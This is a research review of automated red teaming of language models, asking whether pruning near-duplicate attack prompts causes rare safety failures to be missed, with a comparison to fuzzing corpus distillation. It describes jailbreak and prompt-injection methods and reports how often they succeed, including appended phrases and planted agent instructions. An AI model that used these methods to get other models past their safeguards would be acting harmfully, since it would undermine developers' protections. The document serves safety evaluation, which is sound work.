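# Does pruning near-duplicate attacks cause automated red teaming to miss rare failures?

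## Automated red teaming, near-duplicate attacks and the basics of fuzzing

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults before someone else does. Attacks on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, are mostly text prompts. Some are meant to draw out an answer that the developer has trained the model to withhold, and others to make an AI agent follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page or an email. In automated red teaming, a program or model (the attacker) writes the prompts, the system under test (the target) answers them, and a classifier or another model (the judge) labels which answers count as failures.

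These attackers tend to repeat themselves, which is known as mode collapse. One that has found a working trick may produce hundreds of versions of it. According to the short history of the field in *TriPlay-RL* (2026), the first systems, from 2022, had language models write test cases directly, but had limited diversity and low query efficiency. Later systems filtered the candidate prompts or rewarded the attacker for new ones. Pruning includes any rule that drops, overwrites or penalises an attack because it resembles another. A near-duplicate is an attack that the system's similarity measure places within a set threshold of an earlier one. A family is a group of attacks that the pruning rule treats as variants of one another.

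Pruning frees queries for new kinds of attack, but it can also discard the only attack in a group of near-duplicates that works. Researchers have found evidence for both effects. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ran a search against GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and confirmed 47 vulnerabilities across six threat categories. Without the diversity requirement, the search found 39 vulnerabilities, with none in two of the six categories. These are small counts from one target, but the direction makes sense because a search that keeps rewriting its best attack has fewer queries left for other kinds.

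Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) documented the opposite risk in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. They ran one attack, which hides a request behind an invented code, in 36 configurations on 100 harmful requests. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the best configuration succeeded on 81 requests, and the 36 together succeeded on all 100. Against the more resistant Llama-3.1-8B, the best configuration succeeded on 17 requests, and the 36 together succeeded on 43. A tester who kept only the best configuration would have missed 26 requests on which Llama-3.1-8B fails.

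*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested close paraphrases of short texts that give the target model, Llama-2-13B-chat from 2023, a personality. The paraphrases tended to produce similar attack success rates (here the share of harmful requests on which the attack works). This would favour pruning if the paraphrases also succeeded on the same requests, but similar rates don't establish that. Two paraphrases can each work on 20 requests out of 50 and have only a handful of those in common. Maple and colleagues measured the combined total, meaning the requests on which at least one variant worked, but their variants were settings of an attack rather than rewordings. Neither work directly tests what happens when a filter drops a close paraphrase of an attack.

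### One cycle and its costs

A cycle begins with a goal, such as getting a customer-service agent to reveal another customer's address. The attacker writes a prompt to achieve it, and the tester pays for the tokens, the word fragments by which providers price model use. In many set-ups the attacker can learn only from the target's visible replies. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) worked under that restriction, with no access to the targets' weights or internal states. Other developers give the attacker more information. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's trained attacker receives a record of the target's behaviour and feedback from judge models after each try.

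Querying the target often costs more than writing the attack. *AMT-X* (2026), which describes attacks spread over several turns of conversation, reports a cost per attack of $0.020 for the attacker and $0.046 for the target. A filter that removes a prompt after the attacker has written it but before the target answers can therefore still save about two thirds of the combined cost of that attack. When the target is an AI agent, each attempt requires a full agent run, including tool calls. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of attacks on such agents, therefore measures budgets in tokens generated by the model servers and allots each attacker 147 million tokens, or 51 hours on one graphics processor.

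The judge then scores the answer. This takes one or more further model calls, and judging errors can outweigh the effects of all the earlier steps. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored attacks written in languages with little training data. A keyword check gave a mean success rate of 96.0%, while a language model following a published scoring guide gave 2.7%. Better judges exist, such as the one in *When Scanners Lie* (2026), which agreed with a human annotator on 93.0% of 200 samples.

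For rare failures, the judge's most important errors are the successful attacks it misses. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked their judge, a combination of three automated evaluators, against human labels for 600 responses. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unsuccessful attacks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At that rate, a failure that appears only once in a campaign would have nearly a one in four chance of being missed. Near-duplicates reduce this risk. If the judge's errors were independent, it would miss all three of a set of successful variants about 1.3% of the time. Similar attacks probably draw similar responses, so the errors are likely to coincide and the real protection is weaker than that, but a pruning rule that keeps only one variant gives up whatever protection there is.

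Human review is the slowest step. Five members of FAR.AI's red team, the group behind the leaderboard, labelled those 600 responses, and a second annotator labelled a fifth of them. Reviewers then rechecked the 84 cases where the judge and the human disagreed. Wei and colleagues estimate that their own system costs $12.50 per vulnerability found and saves 3.9 hours of human labour compared with expert testing.

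Finally, the system keeps or drops the attack. Kept attacks go into an archive, which the attacker draws on in later cycles. The judge that guides this choice may differ from the one that produces the final count. In the red-team study of Fable 5, one method searched a branching tree of attacks. In its latest round, the attacker model scored the branches, while a separate panel of judges ruled on the results. A low score during the search can end a line of attack before any of it reaches the panel.

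### Where pruning happens

Pruning can enter this cycle at four places, and the tester loses something different at each.

A similarity filter removes attacks before they are sent to the target, so there is no record of whether they would have worked. This is true whatever similarity measure the filter uses, though choosing a measure is a separate problem. *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (2026) describes a similar filter for the examples used to train an attacker. Its pipeline computed the cosine similarity between inputs (a score for how closely two texts match once software has turned them into lists of numbers) and removed those that were alike, which left 2,500.

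In the archive, pruning happens after the search has run and scored an attack, when it overwrites or discards that attack in favour of a similar one. Wei and colleagues keep prompts that raise the vulnerability score or add a new variation, and discard redundant or low-impact variants. If a discarded prompt had caused a failure, a log can preserve the result, but the search loses any attacks it might later have derived from that prompt.

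When developers train the attacker by reinforcement learning, they can build the penalty into its reward, so that an attack resembling earlier ones gets a lower reward. The attacker then learns to write fewer attacks of that sort. No attacks are deleted, so the logs contain no list of what it skipped. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that adding a diversity term sometimes produced a more varied and more successful attacker, but made training collapse in other runs.

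Merging comes after success, when the tester groups similar findings and counts each group as one, or as little more than one. Timm and colleagues do this in estimating what it costs to break a model. They describe each attack as a set of techniques and measure the overlap between two attacks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out techniques common to every attack. The effective number of distinct successes is then

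N = (Σ w)² / (wᵀ R w),

where w lists the weight of each attack, which reflects how likely it is to pass their reliability tests, and R is the table of pairwise overlaps. Ten equally weighted attacks with nothing in common give N = 10, and ten identical ones give N = 1. The discount is steep in between: ten attacks with a pairwise overlap of one half count as 1.8. Merging saves no queries, because the target has answered them all by then, but it does save reviewers' time. It is also the easiest kind of pruning to undo, provided the tester keeps the original records.

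Some selection rules remove attacks because they rarely succeed, not because they resemble other attacks. The techniques in the FAR.AI study combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, and the testers ran 1,500. For each model and subject area, they then dropped any attack that succeeded on fewer than four of eight sample requests. This rule ignores similarity between attacks, but it can still remove rare failures. A campaign that also prunes near-duplicates needs to record which rule removed each attack.

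### Few prompts, few responses, severe harm

Testers call a failure rare either because few prompts trigger it or because many prompts can trigger it, but each does so in only a small share of its responses. The second case is possible because a language model usually samples its answers and can reply differently to the same prompt. The elicitation probability is the chance that one sampled response to a fixed prompt shows the unwanted behaviour.

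Suppose a family has 100 variants. In the first case, only one variant causes the failure, and it does so every time. A tester who keeps one variant at random has a 1% chance of keeping that one, and repeating any other variant will not reveal the failure. In the second case, every variant causes the failure in 1% of its responses. Running each variant once gives a 63% chance of seeing the failure at least once, and so does running one variant 100 times. Pruning therefore does not lower the chance of finding the failure in the second case, as long as the tester uses the saved queries for repeats. A tester who runs each variant only once cannot always distinguish the two cases, because either may produce exactly one failure in 100 responses.

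Real models do have low-probability failures. Nguyen and colleagues found that repeated sampling can expose unsafe behaviour after an initial refusal, which they took as a sign that safety training had made the behaviour less likely without removing it. Timm and colleagues allow for this in their baseline test by sending each request to the model ten times without an attack and counting it as answered if any response passes. Ten tries would still miss a failure with a 1% chance per response about 90% of the time. The same effect complicates Maple and colleagues' result. They drew one response per request from each of 36 configurations, so part of the gain from using all 36 may have come from drawing 36 responses.

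Severity is separate from frequency. A failure may be disastrous even if only one phrasing triggers it, once in a thousand answers. Wei and colleagues have experts rate each finding from 1 to 10 on severity, breadth (how easily similar prompts trigger it), novelty and reproducibility. This is more careful than most practice, but they then merge the ratings into one score, with weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and call a finding high-severity at 7.0 or above. A failure with the top rating for severity and novelty but the bottom rating for breadth and reproducibility would score 6.4 and miss the high-severity list because it is rare.

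### Fuzzing in brief

Much of the reasoning behind pruning comes from fuzzing, which tests a program by running it on many generated inputs. AFL (American Fuzzy Lop) and its successor AFL++ are widely used fuzzers. The tester supplies a few ordinary files of the type the program reads. These are the first seeds, the inputs that the fuzzer keeps to mutate, and the full set of seeds is the corpus. According to AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach*, the fuzzer takes the next seed from a queue, trims it to the smallest size that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, and mutates it repeatedly. It may flip bits, add small numbers, or delete and copy blocks of data. It may also splice, which The Fuzzing Book's *Greybox Fuzzing* describes as joining the first half of one input to the second half of another. If a mutated input makes the program take a new route through its code, the fuzzer adds that input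 to the queue as a seed.

A program consists of blocks of instructions that run straight through, and each jump from one block to another is an edge. A run has gone "somewhere new" when it uses an edge that no earlier run has used. The fuzzer adds code at the branch points to record which edges each run uses, and this record is the coverage. AFL++'s *Technical Details* gives the example of one run through blocks A, B, C, D, E and a later one through A, B, D, C, E. Both visit the same five blocks, but the later run uses three new edges, B–D, D–C and C–E. Tracking edges is useful because security flaws have more to do with unexpected transitions than with reaching a new block.

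A fuzzer looks for crashes, in which the program receives a fatal signal from the operating system and stops. AFL++ treats a crash as unique if its path includes a transition absent from earlier crashes, though its manual notes that one bug can inflate the count early in a run. Established practice also discourages near-duplicates among the seeds, the inputs a run starts with. The guide to AFL advises testers to supply several seeds only if they are functionally different. By that rule, someone testing image software gains nothing from dozens of similar holiday snapshots.

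Fuzzing can run far more tests than red teaming can afford. The sample status screen in the AFL++ manual shows 27.4 million executions in about eight and a half hours. *AMT-X* reports a cost of $0.046 per attack for the target alone, so that many attacks would cost about $1.26 million.

The parts of the two methods correspond roughly as follows.

| Fuzzing | Automated red teaming |
|---|---|
| Program under test | Target |
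| Seed | Attack prompt kept for rewriting |
| Mutation of bits and blocks | Rewording or recombination by the attacker |
| Corpus | Archive |
| Coverage of edges between blocks | Similarity scores, or a map of attack types reached |
| Crash | Answer that the judge marks as a failure |
| Grouping of crashes by execution path | Merging of reports about similar attacks |
| Same input, almost always the same path | Same prompt, possibly a different answer each time |

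## What pruning saves and what it misses under a fixed budget

Pruning loses nothing when all the attacks in a family have the same elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response to a fixed prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability depends on the prompt, the target and the sampling settings. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, can change it even for the same prompt. To estimate it, a tester samples many responses and takes the share that shows the behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the highest of these probabilities to forecast failures at larger scale. They found many prompts with probabilities above zero but below 1%, including attacks that the target usually refuses.

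Take a family of m variants that pursue the same goal, with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₘ. If the tester samples one response to each, and the responses are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₘ).

When all the probabilities equal p, this becomes 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ, which is also the chance of seeing the failure in m responses to any single variant. The tester can then drop the other variants and use the queries on repeats or on another family. When the probabilities differ, repeating one randomly chosen variant is less likely, on average, to find the failure than trying several. Suppose a family has two variants, one that works half the time and one that never works. Querying each once has a 50% chance of finding the failure. Picking one at random and querying it twice has a 37.5% chance, because half the time both queries go to the variant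 that never works.

Keeping the strongest variant avoids this loss only if the tester has already measured which variant is strongest for the goal in question. The best of the 36 configurations that Maple and colleagues ran still failed on some requests where weaker ones succeeded.

### Fifty families and fifty queries

A tester has 2,500 possible attacks, in 50 families of 50 variants, and can make only 50 queries. Strict pruning (breadth) queries one random variant from each family. The opposite strategy (depth) chooses one family and queries each of its variants once. The table gives the chance of finding the failure in three situations. In all of them, a working variant succeeds half the time and every other variant always fails.

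| What works | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| One variant out of 2,500 | 1% | 1% |
| Every variant in one family | 50% | 2% |
| One variant, and a partial signal points to its family | 1% | 50% |

If only one variant works and the tester has no other information, pruning makes no difference, because grouping the attacks into families doesn't help the tester find that variant. Any 50 different attacks from the 2,500 have a 2% chance of including it, and it works half the time it is tried.

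When a whole family works, breadth always queries one of its members, so it succeeds half the time. Depth has a one in 50 chance of querying the right family, but almost always succeeds if it does. Pruning therefore has a large advantage in this case.

Depth becomes the better choice when a signal points to the right family, such as a reply that refuses the request but reveals a detail, or a judge's score slightly above the usual level. A pruning rule that compares only the wording of attacks can't detect this signal, so the search moves on to the next family. The signal doesn't have to be reliable. If it identifies the right family a fraction q of the time, depth finds the failure with probability q/2, which beats breadth once q exceeds 2%, the accuracy of a blind guess.

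The table's figures don't count the queries needed to get the signal. If the tester must query every family once to get it, that uses the whole budget and leaves none for the deeper search. With 100 queries, however, the tester can use 50 for scouting and 50 on the family that looks promising. This gives about a 50% chance of finding the failure, compared with 2% for 100 attacks chosen without the signal.

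So far, the tester has been able to return to variants that the search skipped. Suppose instead that the pruning rule keeps one random variant per family and permanently deletes the rest. If only one variant works, it has a 2% chance of surviving, so later queries can't raise the chance of finding the failure above 2%. A tester who only postpones the other variants can reach 50% by querying all 2,500 once, or 75% by querying them all twice.

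The loss from pruning therefore depends on how much the variants in a family differ, whether the pruning rule ignores useful signals, and whether discarded variants can be recovered. A tester can choose the rule and keep the discarded variants, but needs to measure how much variants differ because that depends on the target.

### How much near-identical prompts differ

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured this for ordinary test questions. They made small changes to each question that left the correct answer the same, and split the variation in a model's results into two parts:

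total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

If we call a question and its rewordings a family, the last term measures what pruning could miss. It is zero when all the variants behave alike, but for some models it made up as much as half of the total. That share is an upper limit on the effect of wording, because the researchers sampled only one response per variant and so could not separate wording from chance.

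The size of an edit did not reliably predict its effect. Word-level noise such as typos and odd spacing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by up to 6.5 points, averaged over six tests, while paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4 points. A filter that compares texts would normally rate a typo as a smaller change than a paraphrase. These scores measure accuracy, and the edits may affect a model's refusals differently.

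The most direct evidence on harmful requests comes from *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026). They prepared 370 requests in five forms: the original English, a paraphrase made by translating it out of English and back, a Chinese version, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every form at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next word. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests drew a safe answer in the original form but an unsafe one in at least one other form.

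No single form was the most dangerous for every model, so a tester could not have known in advance which one to keep. On average, one form exposed about 53% of the requests that all five exposed together, and reaching 85% took about three forms.

The gap was widest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the most successful form drew unsafe answers to 14.9% of requests and the five together to 27.8%. The combined figure would have been 14.9% if the forms had all worked on the same requests, and about 42% if they had worked independently. The actual figure is about halfway between, so the forms overlap a good deal but are far from interchangeable.

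Some filters wouldn't treat all five forms as near-duplicates. A filter that compares words would keep the Chinese version, while one that compares meaning across languages might drop it. The result therefore applies most directly to filters that keep only one attack per meaning.

Maple and colleagues found much less overlap in a second experiment. They used PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites a prompt after reading the target's replies, and gave the rewriting model three different sets of instructions. After one round against Mistral-7B, the three versions succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one version succeeded on 48%. If their successes had been independent, that combined figure would have been 49%. A tester who kept only the best version would have missed half of those requests. Rerunning the best version might recover some of them, since PAIR writes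 a different prompt each time.

Very low failure rates are harder to interpret. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compares translated test requests with paraphrases of them in 44 languages. On Qwen3.5-27B, the attack success rate (the share of prompts that work) was 0.2% for the main wording and 0.3% for the paraphrases. Of the 396 combinations of request and language where the two rates differed, paraphrases did better in 280 and the main wording in 116, which suggests that each reaches failures the other misses. But every request had two paraphrased templates and only one main template, which alone would produce a split of roughly two to one when failures are this rare. The evidence is firmer for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, where the rates were 9.3% and 11.2% and paraphrases did better in 43 of the 44 languages.

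In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, the same attack had quite different success rates with some near-identical personality texts. Ten paraphrases of the "agreeable" personality all scored at least 0.91 out of 1 for similarity to the original. The attack succeeded on 6% of requests with the original text and on between 8% and 32% with the paraphrases. The paraphrased text was the target's background instructions, so this is only indirect evidence about rewording an attack.

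The attacks in some families do behave alike. *GitInject* (2026) tested planted instructions against an AI coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It used ten paraphrases of each of two attacks and placed every paraphrase in two locations that the agent reads. All 20 attempts succeeded in one location, and all 20 failed in the other. Keeping only one wording of each attack would have lost nothing here, but a filter that compared the text and ignored its location could have discarded every attack that worked. The 20 failures also don't prove that the second location is safe, because 20 attempts with a 14% chance of success each would all fail about one time in 20.

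Stronger models may answer factual questions more consistently, but that consistency evidently doesn't carry over to refusals. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini gave nearly the same yes-or-no answer however the question was phrased, while the weaker Llama 3.1 was closer to an even split. Yet Zhou and colleagues measured the widest gap between forms on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

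### Repeated responses to one prompt

A tester who prunes near-duplicate attacks can use the saved queries to sample more responses to the remaining prompts, which can reveal many failures that a single response misses. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023, with no attack added. Their Qwen3 judge found no successes with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request it found at least one success for half of the requests. An informal manual check put that share at about 42%. A keyword check counted every request as a success because each had at least one response without the usual refusal phrases, though some of those responses were incoherent.

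Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sampled 20 responses to each of 876 harmful requests, using four temperatures and five random seeds. The targets were four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Labels varied among responses to the same request for 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. Judging differences account for some of this variation. On two of the models, Larsen compared two judges, and removing the responses on which they disagreed reduced the share of requests with varying labels from 26.8% to 17.5%.

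Larsen recommends at least three responses per request, because the most common label among three matches the most common label among all 20 for about 95% of requests. This standard is wrong for rare failures, because a request that draws compliance once in 20 responses counts as a refusal by majority. Three responses would reveal that compliance only 14% of the time, and a tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing it needs 59 responses.

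Chance also complicates the studies of wording, because a paraphrase may get a different result only through random sampling. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't fully remove this variation. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that verdicts changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases between identical runs at that setting, because the way a server groups requests alters the order of its calculations. Larsen found changes for 5% to 12% of requests, including errors by the judge. Zhou and colleagues checked for chance variation by sending the original form of each request five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. No request went from safe to unsafe, so wording does explain the difference between originals and paraphrases on those two models. They did not run the check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the difference was largest.

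### Sampling the long tail

If a tester samples enough responses, does it still matter which variant they come from? *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) sampled up to 1,024 responses per request, far more than the other studies. It tested four open models on 100 requests from each of four collections of harmful requests. It also tested a way to prune responses while the target is still writing them.

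Their method begins with 1,024 openings of 64 tokens each. It keeps a smaller set A of n openings, chosen to make the following sum as large as possible:

(average quality of the openings in A) + λ × (average distance between pairs in A).

Quality is the probability the target assigns to the text. Distance is computed from the target's internal representation of each opening, and λ sets the weight given to variety. The target extends the selected openings, the method selects again, and the cycle ends with 64 or 16 complete responses. The method is therefore likely to drop similar openings before the target has generated many tokens from them.

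The table shows attack success rates averaged over the four collections. A request counts as a success if at least one of its completed responses is successful.

| Target | 16 plain samples | 64 plain samples | 1,024 plain samples | Pruned to 16 | Pruned to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 21% | 43% | 88% | 86% | 91% |
| Llama-2-13B | 48% | 77% | 100% | 82% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67% | 87% | 99% | 86% | 98% |
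| Qwen3-14B | 45% | 74% | 99% | 78% | 98% |

Pruning to 64 responses kept nearly all the successes of the full 1,024 because most of the redundant responses were refusals. Refusals tend to resemble one another and to differ from harmful answers, so removing responses with similar openings mainly removes refusals. Distance from the other responses plays the role of the partial signal in the earlier example. An unsafe answer that begins much like a refusal could be pruned too, and Hajra and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do poorly on targets whose refusals and unsafe answers are hard to tell apart.

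Pruning further lowered success rates. On one collection, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate was 97% with 64 surviving openings and 71% with 16. The method never returns to an opening it has dropped, so it cannot recover those losses.

Pruning compares less favourably with plain sampling than the table suggests, because the table counts finished responses and leaves out the discarded openings. At the maximum lengths, pruning to 16 generates about 94,000 tokens per request, while 16 plain responses generate about 8,000. A fair test on a fixed token budget would compare pruning to 16 with roughly 184 plain responses. Pruning to 64 still saves computing time, taking between 8% and 29% of the time needed for all 1,024 responses.

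The highest success rates also depend heavily on the judge, an automated classifier. If its errors were independent, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 1,000 would count about 64% of requests as failures even when all 1,024 responses to each request were safe.

The most direct test of whether repeats can replace variants used the larger Qwen3-32B. In one collection, 1,024 responses per request exposed failures on only 56% of the requests. When the researchers added a short fixed phrase to the end of every request, 64 responses per request reached 99%. Many similarity filters would treat a request with a few extra words as a near-duplicate of the original. A tester who dropped the longer version and used the freed budget for repeats would have missed failures on more than 40% of the requests.

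Repeated sampling also matters for the variants that remain after pruning. On Qwen2.5-7B, five established methods of searching for attack prompts succeeded on 15% to 48% of requests under their standard settings, most of which allow one response per finished prompt. Sampling sixteen responses per request without a search succeeded on 49%. When Hajra and colleagues sampled more responses to the prompts from three of these methods, the success rates rose. A prompt that a search discarded after one refusal could therefore have been a working attack.

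Hajra and colleagues describe the failures they are looking for as critical, but their classifier gives only a yes or no, so they measured whether attacks succeeded and not how severe the failures were. Zhou and colleagues also used a yes-or-no label. Larsen's labels record how far the target complied, and Nguyen and colleagues used a Qwen3 judge to score how specific and convincing an answer was. A detailed answer to a minor request can score highly on either scale, so Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting severity separately.

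Behaviour may vary less where the harm would be greater. Larsen's data class a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. By that measure, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm requests were. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, 67% of the terrorism requests failed under every personality text, compared with 12% of the requests for malicious software. If this pattern is general, pruning loses fewer severe failures than the overall figures imply. But there were only 12 terrorism requests, and a failure that occurs in 1% of responses to a self-harm request has about an 82% chance of not appearing in 20 responses.

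## Corpus distillation: shrinking the seed set before fuzzing begins

Software testers also prune some inputs before fuzzing starts. Herrera, Friedlander and colleagues (2019), in *Corpus Distillation for Effective Fuzzing*, gathered almost 100,000 PDF files to test Poppler, a library that reads PDFs. Most files in a collection like this make the program run much the same code, so mutating all of them repeats nearly the same tests. Corpus distillation selects a small subset that still reaches every edge (jump between blocks of code) that the full collection reaches, and for Poppler this subset had 189 files.

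Corpus distillation measures similarity by the program's behaviour. Two files count as duplicates if they reach the same edges, however different their contents, but if two files differ by one byte and each reaches code that no other file does, distillation keeps both. A filter that compares the wording of attack prompts has no such record of behaviour.

### The fewest seeds that reach every edge

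The goal of distillation is to find the fewest seeds that together reach every edge the full collection reaches. This is the minimum set cover problem. No known method solves every large case quickly, so most tools use a greedy algorithm. It picks the seed that reaches the most edges not yet covered, then repeats until every edge is covered.

The greedy choice can't go too far wrong. Suppose the best possible selection has k seeds and U has n edges. At every step, those k seeds between them cover whatever edges remain, so at least one of them covers 1/k or more of the remainder. The greedy algorithm picks a seed at least as good as that one. After t picks, the number of edges left is therefore at most

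n(1 − 1/k)ᵗ < n e^(−t/k).

Once t reaches k ln n, this number is below 1, so every edge is covered. The greedy selection therefore needs at most k ln n seeds, rounded up. If 20 seeds could cover 10,000 edges, the greedy selection would use at most 185.

If seed A reaches edges 1 and 2, seed B reaches 3 and 4, and seed C reaches 2 and 3, the smallest cover is A and B, so distillation drops C. The greedy algorithm finds this cover if it starts with A or B. But each seed reaches two edges, so the algorithm has to break a tie, and if it starts with C, it keeps all three seeds.

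Only C takes edges 2 and 3 in the same run. If the code at edge 2 reserves too little memory and the code at edge 3 writes to it, C itself could run safely while a slightly longer version of C would crash the program. Without C, the fuzzer has to combine edges 2 and 3 again, perhaps by splicing A and B. The coverage record doesn't show this loss, because the total is four edges with or without C.

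### How afl-cmin, MinSet and MoonLight differ

The version of MinSet that Herrera and colleagues tested records only whether a seed takes an edge, then applies the greedy algorithm. Other versions also use a file's size or running time.

The tool that comes with AFL, afl-cmin, also records roughly how often a seed takes each edge, so it treats a file that sends the program round a loop once as different from one that sends it round 50 times. For each combination of edge and frequency, afl-cmin finds the smallest file that produces it, then selects greedily from these files. Because its record is finer, it keeps more files, leaving 1,318 for Poppler.

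MoonLight, by Herrera and colleagues, represents the data as a table with a row for each seed and a column for each edge. It keeps any seed that is the only one to reach some edge, and removes any seed whose edges are all reached by a single other seed. When it takes file size into account, it removes such a seed only if it is also the larger of the two files. It makes a greedy choice only when neither step applies. In the example above, A is the only seed that reaches edge 1 and B is the only one that reaches edge 4, so MoonLight keeps both and drops C without having to break a tie. The tested version minimises total file size. For Poppler, it kept 209 files, 20 more than MinSet, but they took up 17 megabytes instead of 23.

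### Full, distilled and empty corpora compared

Herrera and colleagues gathered 2.8 million files in 13 formats, then removed exact copies and large files, which left about 944,000. They started the fuzzer from five kinds of corpus: the full collection, the three distilled ones, and an "empty" corpus. The empty corpus was one tiny file, often with just enough content to pass the program's format checks. They ran each combination of program and corpus for 30 trials of 18 hours, and the whole comparison used over 34 years of processor time. They manually traced the crashes in six real-world programs to 33 bugs.

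| Starting corpus | Files for Poppler | Bugs found, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99,984 | 16 |
| afl-cmin | 1,318 | 29 |
| MinSet | 189 | 27 |
| MoonLight | 209 | 29 |
| Empty | 1 | 15 |

No single corpus led to all 33 bugs. Herrera and colleagues counted seven misses for afl-cmin, six for MinSet and five for MoonLight, and concluded that afl-cmin was the least useful of the three. But they counted some bugs in SoX, an audio converter, once for MP3 files and again for WAV files. Counting each bug once, as the table does, gives afl-cmin and MoonLight the same number of misses.

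Chance could also explain many of the misses, because a number of the bugs turned up in only one to three of the 30 trials. If the fuzzer has a 5% chance of finding a bug in each trial, it will miss that bug in all 30 about a fifth of the time. One SoX bug turned up only with MinSet's corpus, in three trials, and the researchers traced it to two seeds that only MinSet had kept. MoonLight had kept three seeds with similar coverage, but AFL gave them about 2.5 million tries per trial, compared with 8 million for MinSet's two. The researchers attributed this difference to the file names, which affect the order in which AFL uses its seeds. Even if MoonLight's seeds were just as good, AFL would have missed the bug in all 30 trials about 40% of the time with that few tries.

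The full corpus contains every seed that the distilled ones do, so its poor result comes from lack of time. For guetzli, a program that compresses JPEG images, AFL could not get through the 120,000 seeds even once in 18 hours, so it never began mutating them. The contrast was clearest for a bug in libarchive, which reads compressed files. All three distilled corpora led to the bug in all 30 trials, and the full corpus never did. But for FreeType, a font library with only 466 seeds, the full corpus led to seven of the eight bugs. Herrera and colleagues therefore call distillation necessary when the starting collection is large (around a thousand files or more) and unhelpful when it is small.

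The empty corpus missed more bugs than any other, but it made a few bugs much easier to find. One memory error in libxml2, which reads XML files, turned up in all 30 trials with the empty corpus (here a single line-break character) and in five to nine of the trials with each of the other corpora. An infinite loop in libtiff, an image library, appeared in 11 trials with the empty corpus and in at most two with any other. The researchers suspect that mutating a real image usually breaks its internal directory, so the program rejects the file, whereas AFL can build a faulty directory from scratch. Distilling a collection of real files can't add starting points that the collection never contained, so Herrera and colleagues suggest adding the empty file to the corpus or fuzzing from it separately.

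### What the 2021 study changed

*Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing* (Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with AFL++ as a second fuzzer and added Magma, a benchmark of known bugs. It also replaced MoonLight with OptiMin, which finds the smallest possible cover. OptiMin turns the task into a logic problem with one strict rule, that at least one kept seed must reach each edge. A standard solver then leaves out as many seeds as the rule allows. This took 141 seconds on average, not counting the time to record the coverage.

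The researchers compared the greedy algorithm's results with the exact minimum. MinSet's corpora were only five seeds larger than the minimum on average and 37 larger at worst, far better than the logarithmic bound guarantees. The corpora from afl-cmin averaged about nine times the minimum. Yet these size differences had no statistically significant effect on the bugs found or the code reached. The researchers withdrew the 2019 ranking, concluding that testers should distil large collections but that the choice of tool is "inconsequential".

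They also changed how they measured speed. In 2019 they averaged the time to find a bug over successful trials only, which makes a corpus look fast if it succeeds rarely but quickly. MinSet's corpus led to one of the SoX bugs in only one of 30 trials, after 1.6 hours, so the reported average was 1.6 hours. The 2021 method counts each failed trial as the full 18 hours, which would raise that average to about 17.5 hours. This correction matters especially for rare failures, because most trials miss them.

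The Magma results include evidence for and against pruning. Starting from MinSet's corpora, the fuzzers found seven bugs that they missed when starting from the full corpus. Six of these were in Poppler, where neither fuzzer could get through the full collection once. All seven fuzzers in an earlier evaluation had missed two of the Poppler bugs, despite using more than 200,000 hours of processor time. That evaluation had not started from the new collection of PDFs, so the new PDFs partly explain the finds. But the full corpus contained the same PDFs, and fuzzing from it found neither bug, so the fuzzers needed distillation to make use of the PDFs within 18 hours.

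However, MinSet's corpora missed two bugs that the full corpus found. Neither fuzzer found one of them, a libxml2 bug, in a total of 240 trials with the four kinds of distilled corpus. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because AFL found it from the full corpus in 8.7 hours on average, with failed trials counted as 18 hours. The distillation tools had cut 79,032 XML files to between 42 and 132, and something in the discarded files evidently helped AFL find the bug. AFL also covered slightly more of libxml2's code from the full corpus (21.1%) than from the distilled ones (19.5% to 20.8%), although distillation had preserved every edge that AFL could detect at the start. Herrera and colleagues describe distillation by code coverage as "a form of lossy compression", because it can discard program states that add no new edges.

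### Faults lost when test suites shrink

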